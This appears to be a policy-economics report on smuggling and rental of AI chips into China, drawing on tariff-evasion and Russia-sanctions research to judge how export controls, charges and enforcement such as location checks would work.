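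The offset rate depends on how much lawful supply the controls removed, so it can be low even if smuggled chips make up a high share of the existing stock. Chinese companies would probably have bought far more chips without the controls. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that suppliers asked Washington for permission to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. Buyers may have inflated their orders because they expected cuts, but even a quarter of the requested total would be 850,000 chips in half a year, three times Epoch's estimate of the number smuggled in all of 2025.

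### Why these totals cannot yet be paired with prices

The circumvention elasticity depends on changes in quantity, so an error of the same proportion each year doesn't affect it. By Epoch's median estimates, smuggling tripled from 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. If investigators detected a quarter of the trade in both years, discovered smuggling would grow at the same rate as actual smuggling. But if the detected share rose from 20 to 30 per cent as more agents took up the work, a tripling of discovered smuggling would mean that actual smuggling had only doubled.

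Delays in discovery, by contrast, make estimates for recent years too low, because recent smuggling has had less time to surface. The Gigabyte machines in Shanghai came to light about a year after the company shipped them, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. Estimates for 2025 will probably keep changing for some years as similar cases emerge.

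Epoch's quarterly figures aren't separate observations. For 2024, Epoch divided the annual total according to Nvidia's production of H100s one quarter earlier, which puts 18 per cent in the first quarter and 33 per cent in the last. Comparing these figures with grey-market prices would therefore amount to comparing prices with Nvidia's output. The 2025 figures are even less suitable for this purpose, because Epoch allowed for larger dealers during the H20 stop. Some of the increase in that period is therefore an assumption about how smugglers responded, and using it to estimate their response would be circular.

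No comparable estimate covers 2026, when prices moved most, so it is unclear whether smuggling fell after the prosecutions in March or grew along with the price gap. Lawful supply in that year is uncertain too. Washington approved nearly 900,000 chips, more than Epoch's median estimate of all chips smuggled through 2025, but Mathur found large approved orders for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent still marked "not shipped".

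Customs records are the most promising source for a regular series because governments publish them monthly, so an analyst could compare each month's mirror gap with that month's price. But the gap would still depend on how smugglers fill in their forms as well as how many servers they move. When Malaysia began requiring export permits in July 2025, some smugglers presumably stopped declaring servers as servers, which would have widened the gap even if no more chips reached China.

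## What sanctions on Russia and studies of tariff evasion show about responsiveness

No published study appears to have estimated the circumvention elasticity for AI chips. The closest evidence comes from older studies of tariff evasion and from studies of sanctions on Russia, where economists can use customs records to trace sanctioned goods in far more detail than anyone can trace smuggled servers.

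*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) compared monthly American exports of semiconductor products to China with exports of other products and to other countries, from 2017 to August 2024. After new controls, exports of the affected types of chip to China fell by 22 to 36 per cent. The study found no clear sign that American exporters were sending more of these chips to Southeast Asia instead. This is weak evidence about smuggling, because most of Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan and travel inside servers, which customs services record as computers.

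The study also converts the fall in exports into an equivalent export tax of 4 to 7 per cent. Bonnet and colleagues divide the fall by 5, a standard figure from earlier research for how strongly buyers respond to import prices, but it doesn't describe how smugglers respond. The resulting tax seems far too small for a market where B300 servers cost five or six times the American price. This is mainly because the trade categories combine AI chips with ordinary chips that the controls never covered.

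### Missing imports between Hong Kong and China

Fisman and Wei (2003), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, compared Hong Kong's recorded exports to China in 1998 with China's recorded imports from Hong Kong. They set this mirror gap, for each of 1,663 products, against the Chinese tax on the product (tariff plus value-added tax), which averaged 36 per cent. More value went missing where the tax was higher:

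ln(recorded exports) − ln(recorded imports) = a + 2.93 × tax rate

When the tax rises by one percentage point, or 0.01, the ratio of recorded exports to recorded imports rises by about 3 per cent.

The figure of 2.93 is a semi-elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by one percentage point. An elasticity is the percentage change when the other quantity rises by one per cent. A one per cent rise takes a tax of 36 per cent to 36.36 per cent, an increase of 0.36 of a percentage point, so the elasticity of the ratio at that tax is 2.93 × 0.36, or about 1.05.

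This is still not a circumvention elasticity, because the equation describes the ratio between two customs records, not the amount of goods on which importers evaded tax. Converting one into the other requires knowing what share of goods was already missing. The table shows the conversion for three possible shares, assuming the true amount of trade stays the same.

| Share of value missing | Rise in missing value per percentage point of tax | Elasticity at a tax of 36% |
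|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 9.5 |
| 25% | 9% | 3.2 |
| 50% | 3% | 1.1 |

Fisman and Wei describe their result as a 3 per cent increase in evasion. The value of missing goods would rise by that much only if about half was already missing, and the share that was missing cannot be measured from their data. Chinese customs recorded some goods that were only passing through Hong Kong as imports from there, which made the average gap negative. *Tariff Compliance*, a later paper on the same problem, notes that the method measures how evasion changes with the tariff but not how much of the tariff importers pay.

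The evidence that evasion rises with tax is stronger than the evidence on how much it rises. China cut many tariffs in October 1997, and the mirror gap tended to shrink more where the tax fell further. In 1996, for example, the highest-taxed items within a narrow furniture category carried a tax 20 percentage points above the lowest-taxed items, and their mirror gap was 64 per cent larger. After the government made the rates uniform in 1997, the difference in the mirror gap fell to about 3 per cent.

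Fisman and Wei found that importers evaded taxes mainly by describing goods as a similar product with a lower tax, and to a lesser extent by understating their value. They found no sign that importers hid the total quantity. This kind of evasion requires little more than a false form. A chip smuggler also has to falsify forms, but must first find a seller who will supply restricted chips.

Below the median rate of 34 per cent, a higher tax made little difference to evasion. Above it, evasion rose steeply with the tax rate, though the effect weakened again at the highest rates. A fixed cost, such as a bribe or the risk of a set penalty, would explain the threshold, because importers would evade only when the tax saved was large enough to justify it.

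Lawful exemptions also weakened the response. For a product whose importers were all exempt from the tariff, a higher tax had no effect on evasion. For a product with no exemptions, the estimated coefficient was about 16 instead of 2.93. The larger figure is unreliable because few products came close to having no exemptions, and for three-quarters of them at least 68 per cent of imports were exempt. But it suggests that the well-known 3 per cent estimate understates how strongly importers respond when they have no lawful way to avoid the tax.

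### Evasion and changes of supplier

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union, the United States and their allies banned exports of thousands of products to Russia, but China, Turkey and others did not. If Turkey then sells more machine tools to Russia, Turkish factories may be winning customers that German ones have had to give up, or Turkish traders may be buying German machines and sending them on to Russia. Economists call the first trade diversion and the second evasion. Trade diversion in this sense is lawful, unlike the diversion of chips.

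Economists first compare Turkey's sales of sanctioned goods to Russia with its sales of other goods there, to account for general growth in trade between the two countries. They then compare Turkey with neutral countries to account for changes in what Russia wants to buy, such as wartime demand for bearings. But these comparisons cannot distinguish evasion from a change of supplier, because Turkish factories gain most in the goods that Germany has stopped selling. Researchers also need to know where the goods were made, or at least whether Turkey began importing more of them from Germany at the same time.

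Scheckenhofer, Teti and Wanner (2025) found in *Dodging Trade Sanctions?* that after the war began, countries friendly to Russia became 20 percentage points more likely than neutral ones to export military goods there. Western allies also exported more of these goods to the friendly countries. This is good evidence that transshipment happened, but it doesn't show how much, because a country that exports one crate counts the same as one that exports a thousand.

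*Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) uses better data: Russian customs records that list each shipment's country of origin as well as the country that sent it. It matches these records to sanctions that 35 countries had imposed on about 6,000 detailed product codes. Imports of sanctioned goods from the countries that had banned them fell by 60 per cent relative to other imports. Imports of the same products from ten countries friendly to Russia rose by almost 150 per cent, and nearly all of that increase was goods made elsewhere, particularly in the countries with sanctions.

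Total imports of the sanctioned products still fell by 31 per cent, so Russia replaced about half of what it had lost. The true share would be higher if some smuggled goods never appeared in customs records. However, firms that had relied on the banned imports lost 14 per cent of their revenue, and those in science and technology lost about 20 per cent, which suggests that unrecorded imports did not make up the rest.

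Although imports fell on average, Egorov and colleagues found no fall in imports of critical weapons components. Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement*, found that imports of "battlefield goods", the products Western governments consider most important to the war, were only 10 per cent below their pre-sanctions value in the first ten months of 2023. Almost half came from companies based in countries that had imposed sanctions, often through factories in other countries. Nvidia's chips are also made abroad, so these goods are a closer parallel to them than German machine tools are.

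### Why estimates of the replacement differ

Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024), in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, studied how European exporters evade sanctions by declaring that goods will pass through Russia on their way to Kazakhstan, Armenia or Kyrgyzstan, when the goods never leave Russia. These three countries belong to a customs union with Russia, so there are few checks at the border. About half of the abnormal increase in European and British exports to them in 2022 and 2023 never appeared in their import records, and the discrepancy was 30 to 50 per cent greater for sanctioned product groups.

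Yet the total increase in sanctioned exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, including goods that went missing on the way, was only about 10 per cent of the fall in direct exports to Russia. This is consistent with the finding that Russia replaced half, because these were only three of the ten friendly countries, and goods could also travel through Turkey, Hong Kong or the United Arab Emirates.

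Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025), in *Working Around Sanctions. What Cost to Russia?*, report much fuller replacement. By their count, countries without sanctions fully made up for the lost imports in 37 per cent of sanctioned products and 73 per cent of strategic ones. These percentages give every product category equal weight, however much of it Russia imported. They also include replacements from any new supplier, so a Chinese bearing that replaces a German one counts the same as a smuggled German bearing.

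In *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, Ito (2026) tried to isolate re-exports by comparing each country's imports of a product from the EU with its exports of that product to Russia. A one per cent rise in imports from the EU was associated with a rise of mostly 0.02 to 0.03 per cent in exports to Russia. Ito concludes that evidence of re-export is limited and that Russia mainly changed suppliers.

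| Study | Main figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Egorov and colleagues | About half of lost imports replaced | All suppliers and all routes in Russian customs records |
| Chupilkin and colleagues | About 10% of lost exports rerouted | EU and British goods declared for three countries |
| Emlinger and Lefebvre | 37% of sanctioned and 73% of strategic products fully replaced | Number of products, from any new supplier |
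| Ito | 0.02–0.03% more exports to Russia per 1% more imports from the EU | Goods recorded as entering and leaving the same country |

Ito's conclusion conflicts with the finding by Egorov and colleagues that re-exports accounted for almost all of the increase from friendly countries. Their evidence is better on this point because it includes the country of origin, which Ito acknowledges he cannot fully determine from his trade statistics. His method also misses goods lost in transit, since Kazakhstan never records them as imports, and it leaves out American, Japanese and Taiwanese goods.

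The coefficient is hard to interpret because exports of sanctioned goods to Russia rose after 2022 whether or not the exporting country had bought them from the EU. Ito's equation has no separate term for this rise, so the coefficient probably reflects some of it. Its sign and size are therefore weak evidence of whether re-export happened and how common it was.

None of these figures is a circumvention elasticity. The half that Russia replaced is close to an offset rate, although it includes some lawful changes of supplier. But an offset rate gives little information about the elasticity. In the earlier example of a ban on a substitute chip, raising the elasticity from 1 to 4 increased the offset rate only from 29 to 43 per cent, so an estimate of the offset rate with an error of ten percentage points could hardly distinguish between the two elasticities.

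Comparing trade before and after a new ban has a further problem if the product was freely available beforehand, because the price gap was then zero, so its percentage rise is undefined.

### What Russian buyers paid

Russian buyers paid considerably more for sanctioned goods. Emlinger and Lefebvre calculate that Russia's import price index rose by 15.7 per cent between the first and second quarters of 2022. The index understates the rise for any given product because Russia was also switching to cheaper suppliers, whose goods were probably of lower quality. Strategic goods from countries that had not imposed sanctions cost 122 per cent more, after allowing for what other countries paid for the same goods.

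The two economists ruled out other explanations and attribute the general increase mainly to wider profit margins. That explanation is less convincing for strategic goods. Their estimates imply that exporters in countries without sanctions raised their prices for these goods by about 45 per cent, and that the ratio of the price at the Russian border to the exporter's price rose by 53 per cent. Together these produce the 122 per cent increase (1.45 × 1.53 is about 2.22). The economists treat the 53 per cent rise as transport and insurance costs, but it comes from comparing two countries' customs declarations and could also include a middleman's profit.

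Higher prices also make trade values a poor guide to quantities. Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions* gives an example from a Bank of Finland study, *From sanctions to price surges*. By 2024, Russia's imports of Chinese ball bearings had risen 76 per cent in value but fallen 13 per cent in volume, so the price had roughly doubled. The quantity of battlefield goods may likewise have fallen by much more than the 10 per cent fall in their value.

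The Bank of Finland study *From sanctions to price surges* found that Chinese prices to Russia for export-controlled goods rose 87 per cent between 2021 and 2024. News reports compare this with a 9 per cent rise but disagree about what that figure covers. The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025) says that it refers to similar goods shipped to other countries, while Fortune (2025) says that it refers to what other countries charged Russia. The first version is more plausible, because Ukrinform reports that Turkish prices to Russia rose by 25 to 55 per cent, and the study's abstract describes often drastic increases even from countries that had not imposed sanctions. The study concludes that sanctions limited Russia's access to the goods.

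These figures are for machinery. The nearest measure for chips comes from the Kyiv School of Economics, whose KSE Institute tracks the "common high-priority" list, which covers microelectronics as well as goods such as navigation equipment and cameras. *Russia Pays China a Growing Premium for War-Critical Technology* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) puts the premium that Russia paid Chinese suppliers at about 300 per cent in 2025. The premium on smuggled B300 servers in China was in the same range, at about 400 per cent in late November 2026.

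The Russian figure may be too high, however. The premium across all suppliers was considerably lower, and a Russian buyer is unlikely to pay Chinese suppliers four times the normal price for something available more cheaply from Turkey. Some of the premium may come from comparing different goods under the same customs code. KSE Institute's *CHP Q2 2026 Report* (2026) warns that results depend heavily on how analysts combine products sold by weight with those sold by the piece, treat extreme values and choose a benchmark price.

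The premium rose together with China's share of Russia's purchases, either because higher prices attracted more Chinese suppliers or because those suppliers could charge more once Russia had fewer alternatives.

### How far AI chips resemble these goods

Only a handful of companies make advanced AI chips, whereas many make ball bearings. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) argues that this concentration would make it possible to track every new AI chip from the factory to its data centre. The concentration also limits how much smugglers can expand when the price gap widens, because they cannot order more chips from an obscure factory and must divert each extra server from Nvidia's lawful sales. A smuggler who already has a supplier may be able to divert 200 servers instead of 100, but it would be much harder to multiply the whole trade by ten within a few months.

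Concentration also means that the Russian figures for switching suppliers do not apply. A Chinese company that uses a Huawei chip in place of an H100 recovers some of its lost computing power but does not circumvent the control.

Gigabyte used serial numbers to trace its servers, but only after they had reached Shanghai. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for cryptographic checks on chips, notes that investigators pieced together the known cases months or years later. Discovering circumvention that late does little to limit supply while it is happening.

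Better checks could make smugglers less responsive in future. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends several, but says that most rely on documents or other materials from the exporter or owner, who could falsify them. A false document that works for one server may also work for fifty. The check would then add a fixed cost, but once a smuggler had paid it, the check would have little effect on how supply responds.

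Nvidia doesn't provide technical support for smuggled servers, which makes them less valuable to buyers and reduces demand. The lack of support has less effect on the circumvention elasticity, because smugglers have the same reason to respond to a higher price whether or not they offer repairs.

At a price gap of $2.4 million, a server weighing 150 kilograms is worth about $16,000 more per kilogram in China than abroad. Freight is trivial by comparison, so a smuggler can afford a long detour when one route closes. The gap may not always have exceeded Fisman and Wei's threshold. In late 2025 it was only about 12 per cent of the American price of a B300 server, and many potential smugglers may have found the business not worth starting. By late 2026 the gap was far above any plausible threshold. But high value also makes each seizure more costly to smugglers and gives inspectors more reason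 to open the crate.

**An established grey market.** In Russia, new routes appeared within two to four months of the sanctions, but chip smugglers already had routes and customers when the price gap widened in 2026. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, and sellers' claims about their stock implied about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. But even if most of the stock was imaginary, a new smuggler can easily find a dealer. That makes the trade easier to enter and should make supply more responsive.

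The size of the market could also limit further growth. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025, so smugglers may already be using the easiest front companies and distributors, and the next ones may cost more.

**Rental abroad.** The sanctions studies cover nothing like the rental of chips, because Russia could not operate a German machine tool in Istanbul over the internet. While rental was lawful, circumvention as a whole could respond quickly to a shortage, because a company could sign a lease without finding a smuggler. The elasticity of smuggling alone would therefore be lower than that of all circumvention. The November 2026 rule on remote access probably changed both.

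### Which findings carry over

Most of the qualitative findings should apply to chips. Evasion rises when it saves or earns people more money, though a small price gap may have little effect until it covers the fixed costs of evasion. Traders find new routes within months. A ban can raise prices and reduce supply even when much trade continues.

Closing a route probably reduces the trade along it too. In February 2023, the EU restricted the transit through Russia of goods with both civilian and military uses. Chupilkin and colleagues found that unexplained losses of these goods then fell somewhat relative to losses of other goods. They also found less rerouting of products that usually depend on trade finance, such as bank credit for a shipment. This fits the chip cases, where lenders and unusual payments often mattered, although many buyers of smuggled servers can borrow from banks inside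 China.

The size of the effect Fisman and Wei estimated, 2.93, cannot be applied to chip smuggling. Between April and late November 2026, the price gap on a B300 server widened from about 82 to 400 per cent of the American price. If the quantity smuggled rose by 2.93 per cent for each percentage point, compounding, it would have increased more than 10,000-fold. The tax rates in their data were mostly within a few dozen percentage points of one another, and the effect was already weakening at the top of that range.

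The Russian offset rate of about one-half is a more useful comparison, but it is not an estimate for chips. Even within Russia, replacement ranged from partial for most products to apparently complete for critical weapons components. Those components are often small and cheap, and many distributors sell them, so they should be easier to smuggle than AI servers. But Chinese AI companies want advanced chips badly enough to pay several times the normal price.

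Chip quantities suggest an offset rate well below one-half for smuggling alone. If China would have bought a quarter of the chips that suppliers asked to sell it, or about 1.7 million a year, the roughly 280,000 smuggled chips in Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025 would replace only a sixth of them. Adding rented chips, which ChinaTalk put at more than twice the smuggled total, would raise the share to roughly one-half. This matches the Russian figure, but the calculation combines different years and types of chip. It also depends heavily on the assumed demand, since halving it would raise the share to about 100 per cent and doubling it would lower the share to about 25 per cent.

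## How estimates of circumvention could inform the design of controls

An estimate that the offset rate is between 25 and 100 per cent is too imprecise to settle whether the United States should ban a mid-range chip such as the H20. It may still be good enough for decisions about Blackwells, or about whether to spend a few million dollars a year on checking where chips are.

The offset rate matters most when officials decide which chips to ban, because it determines how much computing power a ban takes away. Decisions about hiring inspectors or requiring licences for transit countries depend on how much smuggling falls when it becomes harder. Before restricting rental, a government needs to know how many renters would turn to smugglers instead.

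### When a wider ban is worth its cost

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States bans a chip that supplies Chinese buyers with 100 units of computing power a year. If circumvention replaces 20 per cent of the lost supply, the ban denies China 80 units, but if it replaces 80 per cent, the ban denies only 20. Exporters lose 100 units of lawful sales in both cases, while intermediaries earn rents on 20 units in the first and 80 in the second.

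Let b be the value to the United States of denying one unit, and c the cost to American exporters of losing one lawful sale. Let r be the harm that comes with each unit intermediaries supply, such as bribed officials and better-financed smugglers. With an offset rate of o, the ban is worthwhile if:

b × (1 − o) > c + r × o

The two sides are equal at the break-even offset rate:

o* = (b − c) / (b + r)

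The table sets c at 1 and r at 0.5, so the net results are in multiples of what exporters lose on one sale.

| Value of denying one unit (b) | Net result at 20% offset | Net result at 80% offset | Break-even offset rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 (the chip matters little) | −10 | −115 | 14% |
| 2 | +50 | −100 | 40% |
| 10 (the chip matters greatly) | +690 | +60 | 86% |

If denying a unit is worth less than the lost sale, no offset rate justifies the ban. Under this rule, the harm that comes with the rents is a cost, but the rents themselves are not, because Chinese buyers pay them. Hwang, by contrast, treats large rents as a fault in a control whatever else it achieves.

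Plausible offset rates for the H20 ranged from 9 per cent to 107 per cent. Leaving r aside, a ban is worthwhile only if denying a unit is worth at least 1 / (1 − o) times the lost sale, which is 1.1 times at an offset rate of 9 per cent, 2.4 times at 58 per cent and 50 times at 98 per cent. Above 100 per cent, the ban would increase China's computing power. Supporters and opponents of the H20 ban can therefore both cite defensible estimates. The decision is easier for officials who value a denied Blackwell at ten times the lost sale. The rough estimates of its offset rate, one-sixth for smuggling alone and one-half with rentals, are both well under 86 per cent. Better estimates would be most useful for chips in the middle of the range.

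The cost to exporters also needs an estimate, and it may be smaller than the lost sales suggest. Nvidia recovers some of those sales because it earns the ordinary price on diverted chips. If it can sell every chip it makes, a ban only moves chips from a Chinese customer to one elsewhere, and the cost, c, shrinks to the difference in what the two would pay. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* puts licensed sales to China at about 2.2 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the three months to October 2026. The long-run cost could be larger. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), Jensen Huang argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors, and customers who have rewritten their software for Huawei's chips may not come back.

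Counting units of computing power also treats eighty smuggled servers in eighty offices as equal to eighty in one data center. The scattered servers can answer users' questions but can't easily train a large model together. If the government worries mainly about training, an offset rate in H100e overstates how much training capacity circumvention restores.

### Closing smuggling and rental together

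The offset rate of any one measure depends on which other routes are open. Suppose enforcement removes 100 units of smuggled computing power, and buyers replace 60 by renting abroad and 10 through other smugglers, so they lose 30 units overall. If the government had already closed off rental, the same enforcement could have denied them up to 90. Ending rental likewise achieves less if smuggling is easy, so each measure is more effective when the other is in place.

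Rental was probably the bigger route, supplying about 36 per cent of Chinese companies' computing power at the end of 2025 by ChinaTalk's count. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

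At current prices, few tenants can buy enough smuggled servers to replace the chips they rented. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reports that Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million contract to lease B300s around the time of the November rule on remote access. At the late-November rate of $7.19 per chip per hour, that sum would rent about 2,400 B300s for a year. At $3 million a server in Shenzhen, it would buy 50 servers, or 400 chips. If they kept working until 2032, the smuggled chips might provide a similar total amount of computing, but that would be too late for a company that needs 2,400 chips for a training run this winter.

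Moonshot has other choices, including small lawful rentals, data centres in the United States and Chinese chips. Finding out which of these Moonshot and other former tenants choose would give the first real estimate of how much buyers switch between channels. If a large share of them turned to smugglers, tightening the rental rule further without more enforcement at the ports would mostly enrich the smugglers.

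The November rule restricted rental and required licences for five transit countries on the same day. This was sensible if buyers switch easily between the two channels, but it makes the effect of either change harder to measure.

### Charging for chips instead of banning them

A charge on lawful sales could in principle reduce smuggling and give the US Treasury part of the price gap. Hwang approves of the idea but thinks the 25 per cent charge on H200s barely reduces the incentive to smuggle. The policy has been in force for almost eleven months, but not in conditions that test it well.

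BIS's January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) allows case-by-case review of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X fall within these limits. The bandwidth limit partly makes up for TPP not measuring memory. An exporter must certify that American customers won't face delays, and that its shipments of the product to China and Macau will be at most 50 per cent of its shipments for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of each batch. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

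The 25 per cent charge is a tariff separate from the BIS rule, though both took effect on 15 January, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains. Business Today mistakenly describes it as one of the rule's conditions. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, the seller ships them to the United States for inspection, and customs collects the duty there, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips that go to China directly from another country, so a seller who wants the easier review has to bring them through American customs. The chips are probably routed this way because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

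Chip companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved 879,868 of them, or 26 per cent. Tencent, Baidu and BYD got all the chips they asked for, while Alibaba got 75,000 of roughly 950,000, according to Business Today.

Few of the H200 chips approved for sale to China reached their buyers. In May, TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) described the deal as held up by both American security rules and Beijing's concerns. Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain trivial despite approvals* (2026) reports that a senior American official told Congress in July that Nvidia had shipped "very few" H200s. These were the first deliveries since Washington approved the sales. ByteDance and Tencent were among the buyers that received chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First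 Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, but most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters story, reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting there and that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. Nvidia stopped all shipments in November and gave no public reason.

The estimate of 600,000 chips stockpiled in Hong Kong comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, that is 80,000 chips, while 600,000 chips would be worth $18 billion. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of the stockpile as sales, or the estimate may be too high.

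According to the same Reuters story, the asking price of an H200 server in mainland China was more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, at the end of October. This was about three times the price a year earlier, so smuggling H200s had become more profitable after Washington began to license them. The increase is weaker support for Hwang than it first appears, because a charge can only undercut smugglers if buyers can get the lawful chips, and Beijing was turning most of them back.

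With unlimited licensed sales, an H200 server that costs $300,000 in the United States (an assumed round figure) would cost Chinese buyers $375,000 with the duty. The price gap between the two countries would fall from $600,000 to $75,000, and many smugglers couldn't cover their costs.

The charge applies only to lawful sales of older chips, so Hwang's objection is stronger for Blackwells, which cannot legally be sold to China and are smuggled in. Cheap H200s would still have some effect on Blackwell prices. Blackwell servers cost more than 20 million yuan at the end of October, a little over three times as much as H200 servers, and a B300 has 3.4 times the TPP of an H200. Buyers were therefore paying about the same per unit of computing power for both, which suggests that they see them as close substitutes. If so, unlimited H200 servers at $375,000 would lower the price of a B300 server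 towards 3.4 × $375,000, or about $1.3 million. The gap on a B300 would shrink from roughly $2.4 million to $0.7 million. Some buyers would pay more for newer chips that take up less space and power, and both prices are only quotes. Still, the calculation shows that Hwang is wrong to judge the charge by its size alone.

Allowing unlimited sales means abandoning the export control. If BIS had approved all 3.4 million chips and each had been an H200, they would have more than doubled Chinese companies' computing power, which ChinaTalk estimates was 2.8 million H100e at the end of 2025. A charge suits a chip that the government wants to tax or doesn't much mind selling. The government needs a limit on quantity for a chip it wants to keep out of China, but a limit maintains the price gap.

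If the US government limits exports but sets a low charge, much of the price gap goes to whoever gets a licence. An approved buyer that pays $375,000 for a server worth $900,000 locally gains $525,000, the kind of licence value that Krueger measured in Turkey. That gain may help explain why Alibaba asked for 950,000 chips. The government could instead auction the permitted quantity. Chinese companies would receive the same number of chips and the Treasury would collect most of the difference without anyone estimating the right charge, although Beijing might forbid its companies to bid.

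The 50 per cent cap is also badly designed for limiting rents, because it is tied to American purchases rather than to demand in China. As American companies move on to newer chips, the permitted number of H200s stops growing. If Chinese demand keeps rising, smuggling becomes more profitable.

### Making diversion more expensive

Enforcement can remove some smugglers from the trade or raise costs for everyone in it. The earlier model implies that the better approach depends on the circumvention elasticity, η. The table shows the fall in smuggled servers, assuming a demand response of 0.5.

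| What enforcement does | η = 1 | η = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the number that smugglers will supply at any given price gap | −21% | −7% |
| Doubles the cost and risk of every smuggled server | −21% | −27% |

When η is high, newcomers readily replace anyone the police arrest, so removing half the supply has little lasting effect. A cost that every smuggler bears is harder to escape, because newcomers bear it too. Prosecutions do some of both, since they put particular smugglers out of business and deter others. Requiring licences for exports to transit countries raises every smuggler's costs to the extent that routes avoiding those countries are more expensive.

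*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes ten checks that the government or companies could introduce within about a year. Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as having low effectiveness, because sellers can forge papers. They rate visits by inspectors as highly effective, but visits are slow, costly and intrusive. After the dummy servers in the Super Micro case, they advise inspectors to check that the machines work and look for tampering with the labels.

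One proposal is to ask owners to send in chips, selected at random by serial number, within 24 to 48 hours. An owner in Malaysia, for example, would deliver the chip to a nearby American embassy or trade office, which would check it and return it. This would add little to ordinary maintenance if requests were few, since a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips found that operators already replaced about 0.45 per cent a year because of faults. The embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a substitute chip.

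The ratings are the judgement of Avellar and Grunewald, who did not test the checks on real smugglers. An official can use them to decide which measure to try first, but not to estimate how many fewer servers would reach China.

#### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A location check estimates a chip's distance from a server at a known place by timing the chip's reply to a query. The chip uses a secret key to identify itself. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server. A chip in Shenzhen, roughly 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, could not answer a server in Singapore in less than about 26 milliseconds. A slow reply is weaker evidence of distance, because a busy network can also cause delays.

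The paper estimates that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. Spread over a million chips, the higher running cost is $12.50 per chip per year. The price gap on a B300 was about $300,000 in late November. A check this cheap is probably worth having even if it prevents only a small fraction of diversion, so officials don't need a good estimate of the elasticity before adopting it.

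The check works only once a chip is installed and connected to a network. Servers that go straight from an airport warehouse to Shenzhen never respond. Exporters would therefore have to treat a missing response as a warning, for example by requiring every chip to report from its declared address within a fixed number of weeks. With such a deadline, investigators could have looked for Company-1's servers within months of delivery.

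The Chip Security Act would make such a mechanism compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported that chip companies were resisting it that September. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 26 March 2026. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, the last such approval it needed, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law, but as of 4 December it had not. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring, leaving much of the design to officials.

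Nvidia and other companies had objected through an industry group that tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. Researchers have since demonstrated a basic version on H100s, and Nvidia said on 30 November that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI chips to install its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. The objection about feasibility is therefore hard to sustain. Cost is a fairer concern. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* notes that the act could bring new compliance costs, though these would have to be enormous to matter to a business of Nvidia's size.

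TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips so far, fewer than Megaspeed alone imported. Nvidia hasn't announced a penalty for customers who refuse to install the software. Under an earlier version of the programme, Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every user, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. With a compulsory system that it could inspect, BIS would not have to rely on a company that earns money from diverted chips.

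#### More inspectors and informants

BIS was due to receive $235 million in the January 2026 spending package, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). The administration has requested $450 million for the 2027 fiscal year. At a hearing in July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, called his enforcement unit overburdened, according to Legis1. The extra $215 million equals the price gap on about 90 B300 servers, so it looks small compared with the trade it is meant to stop. BIS also has to police many goods besides chips.

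Nobody has measured how much an additional inspector or investigator reduces diversion, so it is unknown whether the money would reduce smuggling by much. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the full request would close the gap in resources, and they prefer checks by private companies and accredited auditors.

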